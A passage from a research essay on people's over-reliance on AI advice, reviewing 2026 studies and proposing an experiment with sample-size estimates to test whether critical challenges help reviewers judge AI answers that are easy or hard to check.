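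More often, researchers deliberately hold difficulty constant. The three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used only fairly challenging puzzles and law-school admission questions, so that participants would have a reason to look at the AI's help. In at least two of the studies, the AI was right on six questions out of ten. At that accuracy, $g$ needs to be only 1.5 times $l$. These are sensible conditions for studying how people use help, but the results can't show what happens on easier or harder questions.

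*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) varies task difficulty and the AI's quality separately, but with simulated users. Their over-reliance rose from about 0.02 to 0.38 as tasks got harder, and on hard tasks a good AI reduced it from 0.38 to 0.16. These figures follow from the rules the researchers wrote for the simulation, so they are predictions to test on people.

To test whether the gains last as questions get harder, researchers would first need to measure how hard each answer is to check. A separate group could review the AI's answers without a devil's advocate or a prompt to consider the opposite, which would show where people can already tell right from wrong. The researchers could then build easy-to-check and hard-to-check sets in which the AI was right equally often, using mistakes it had actually made. To isolate the effect of a more capable AI, they could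 choose questions that a weak and a strong model answered identically, then show some reviewers the weak model's argument and others the strong model's.

Within each set, some reviewers would list objections, some would read a critic's objections, some would see arguments for both answers, and some would write about something unrelated for the same length of time. If the threshold model is right, a challenge that only adds doubt should raise accuracy on the easy-to-check set and lower it on the hard one. A challenge that helps reviewers tell right answers from wrong ones should also raise accuracy on the easy-to-check set, but without lowering it on the hard one.

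Such an experiment would have to be large because accurate AI systems make few errors to study. If reviewers correct about half of the AI's wrong answers, measuring $g$ to within ten percentage points takes about 190 judgments of wrong answers with the challenge and another 190 without it. If the AI is right 80% of the time, each group therefore needs about 960 judgments in total for each set of questions. If it is right 95% of the time, each group needs about 3,800. These numbers rise if each person judges many answers.

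Researchers could start with data they already have. Many of these experiments included people who worked without a challenge, and researchers could use their results to sort the questions by how hard they were to check. To avoid mistaking chance for difficulty, they would have to sort the questions using half of those people's results and compare the results of people who received the challenge with the other half.
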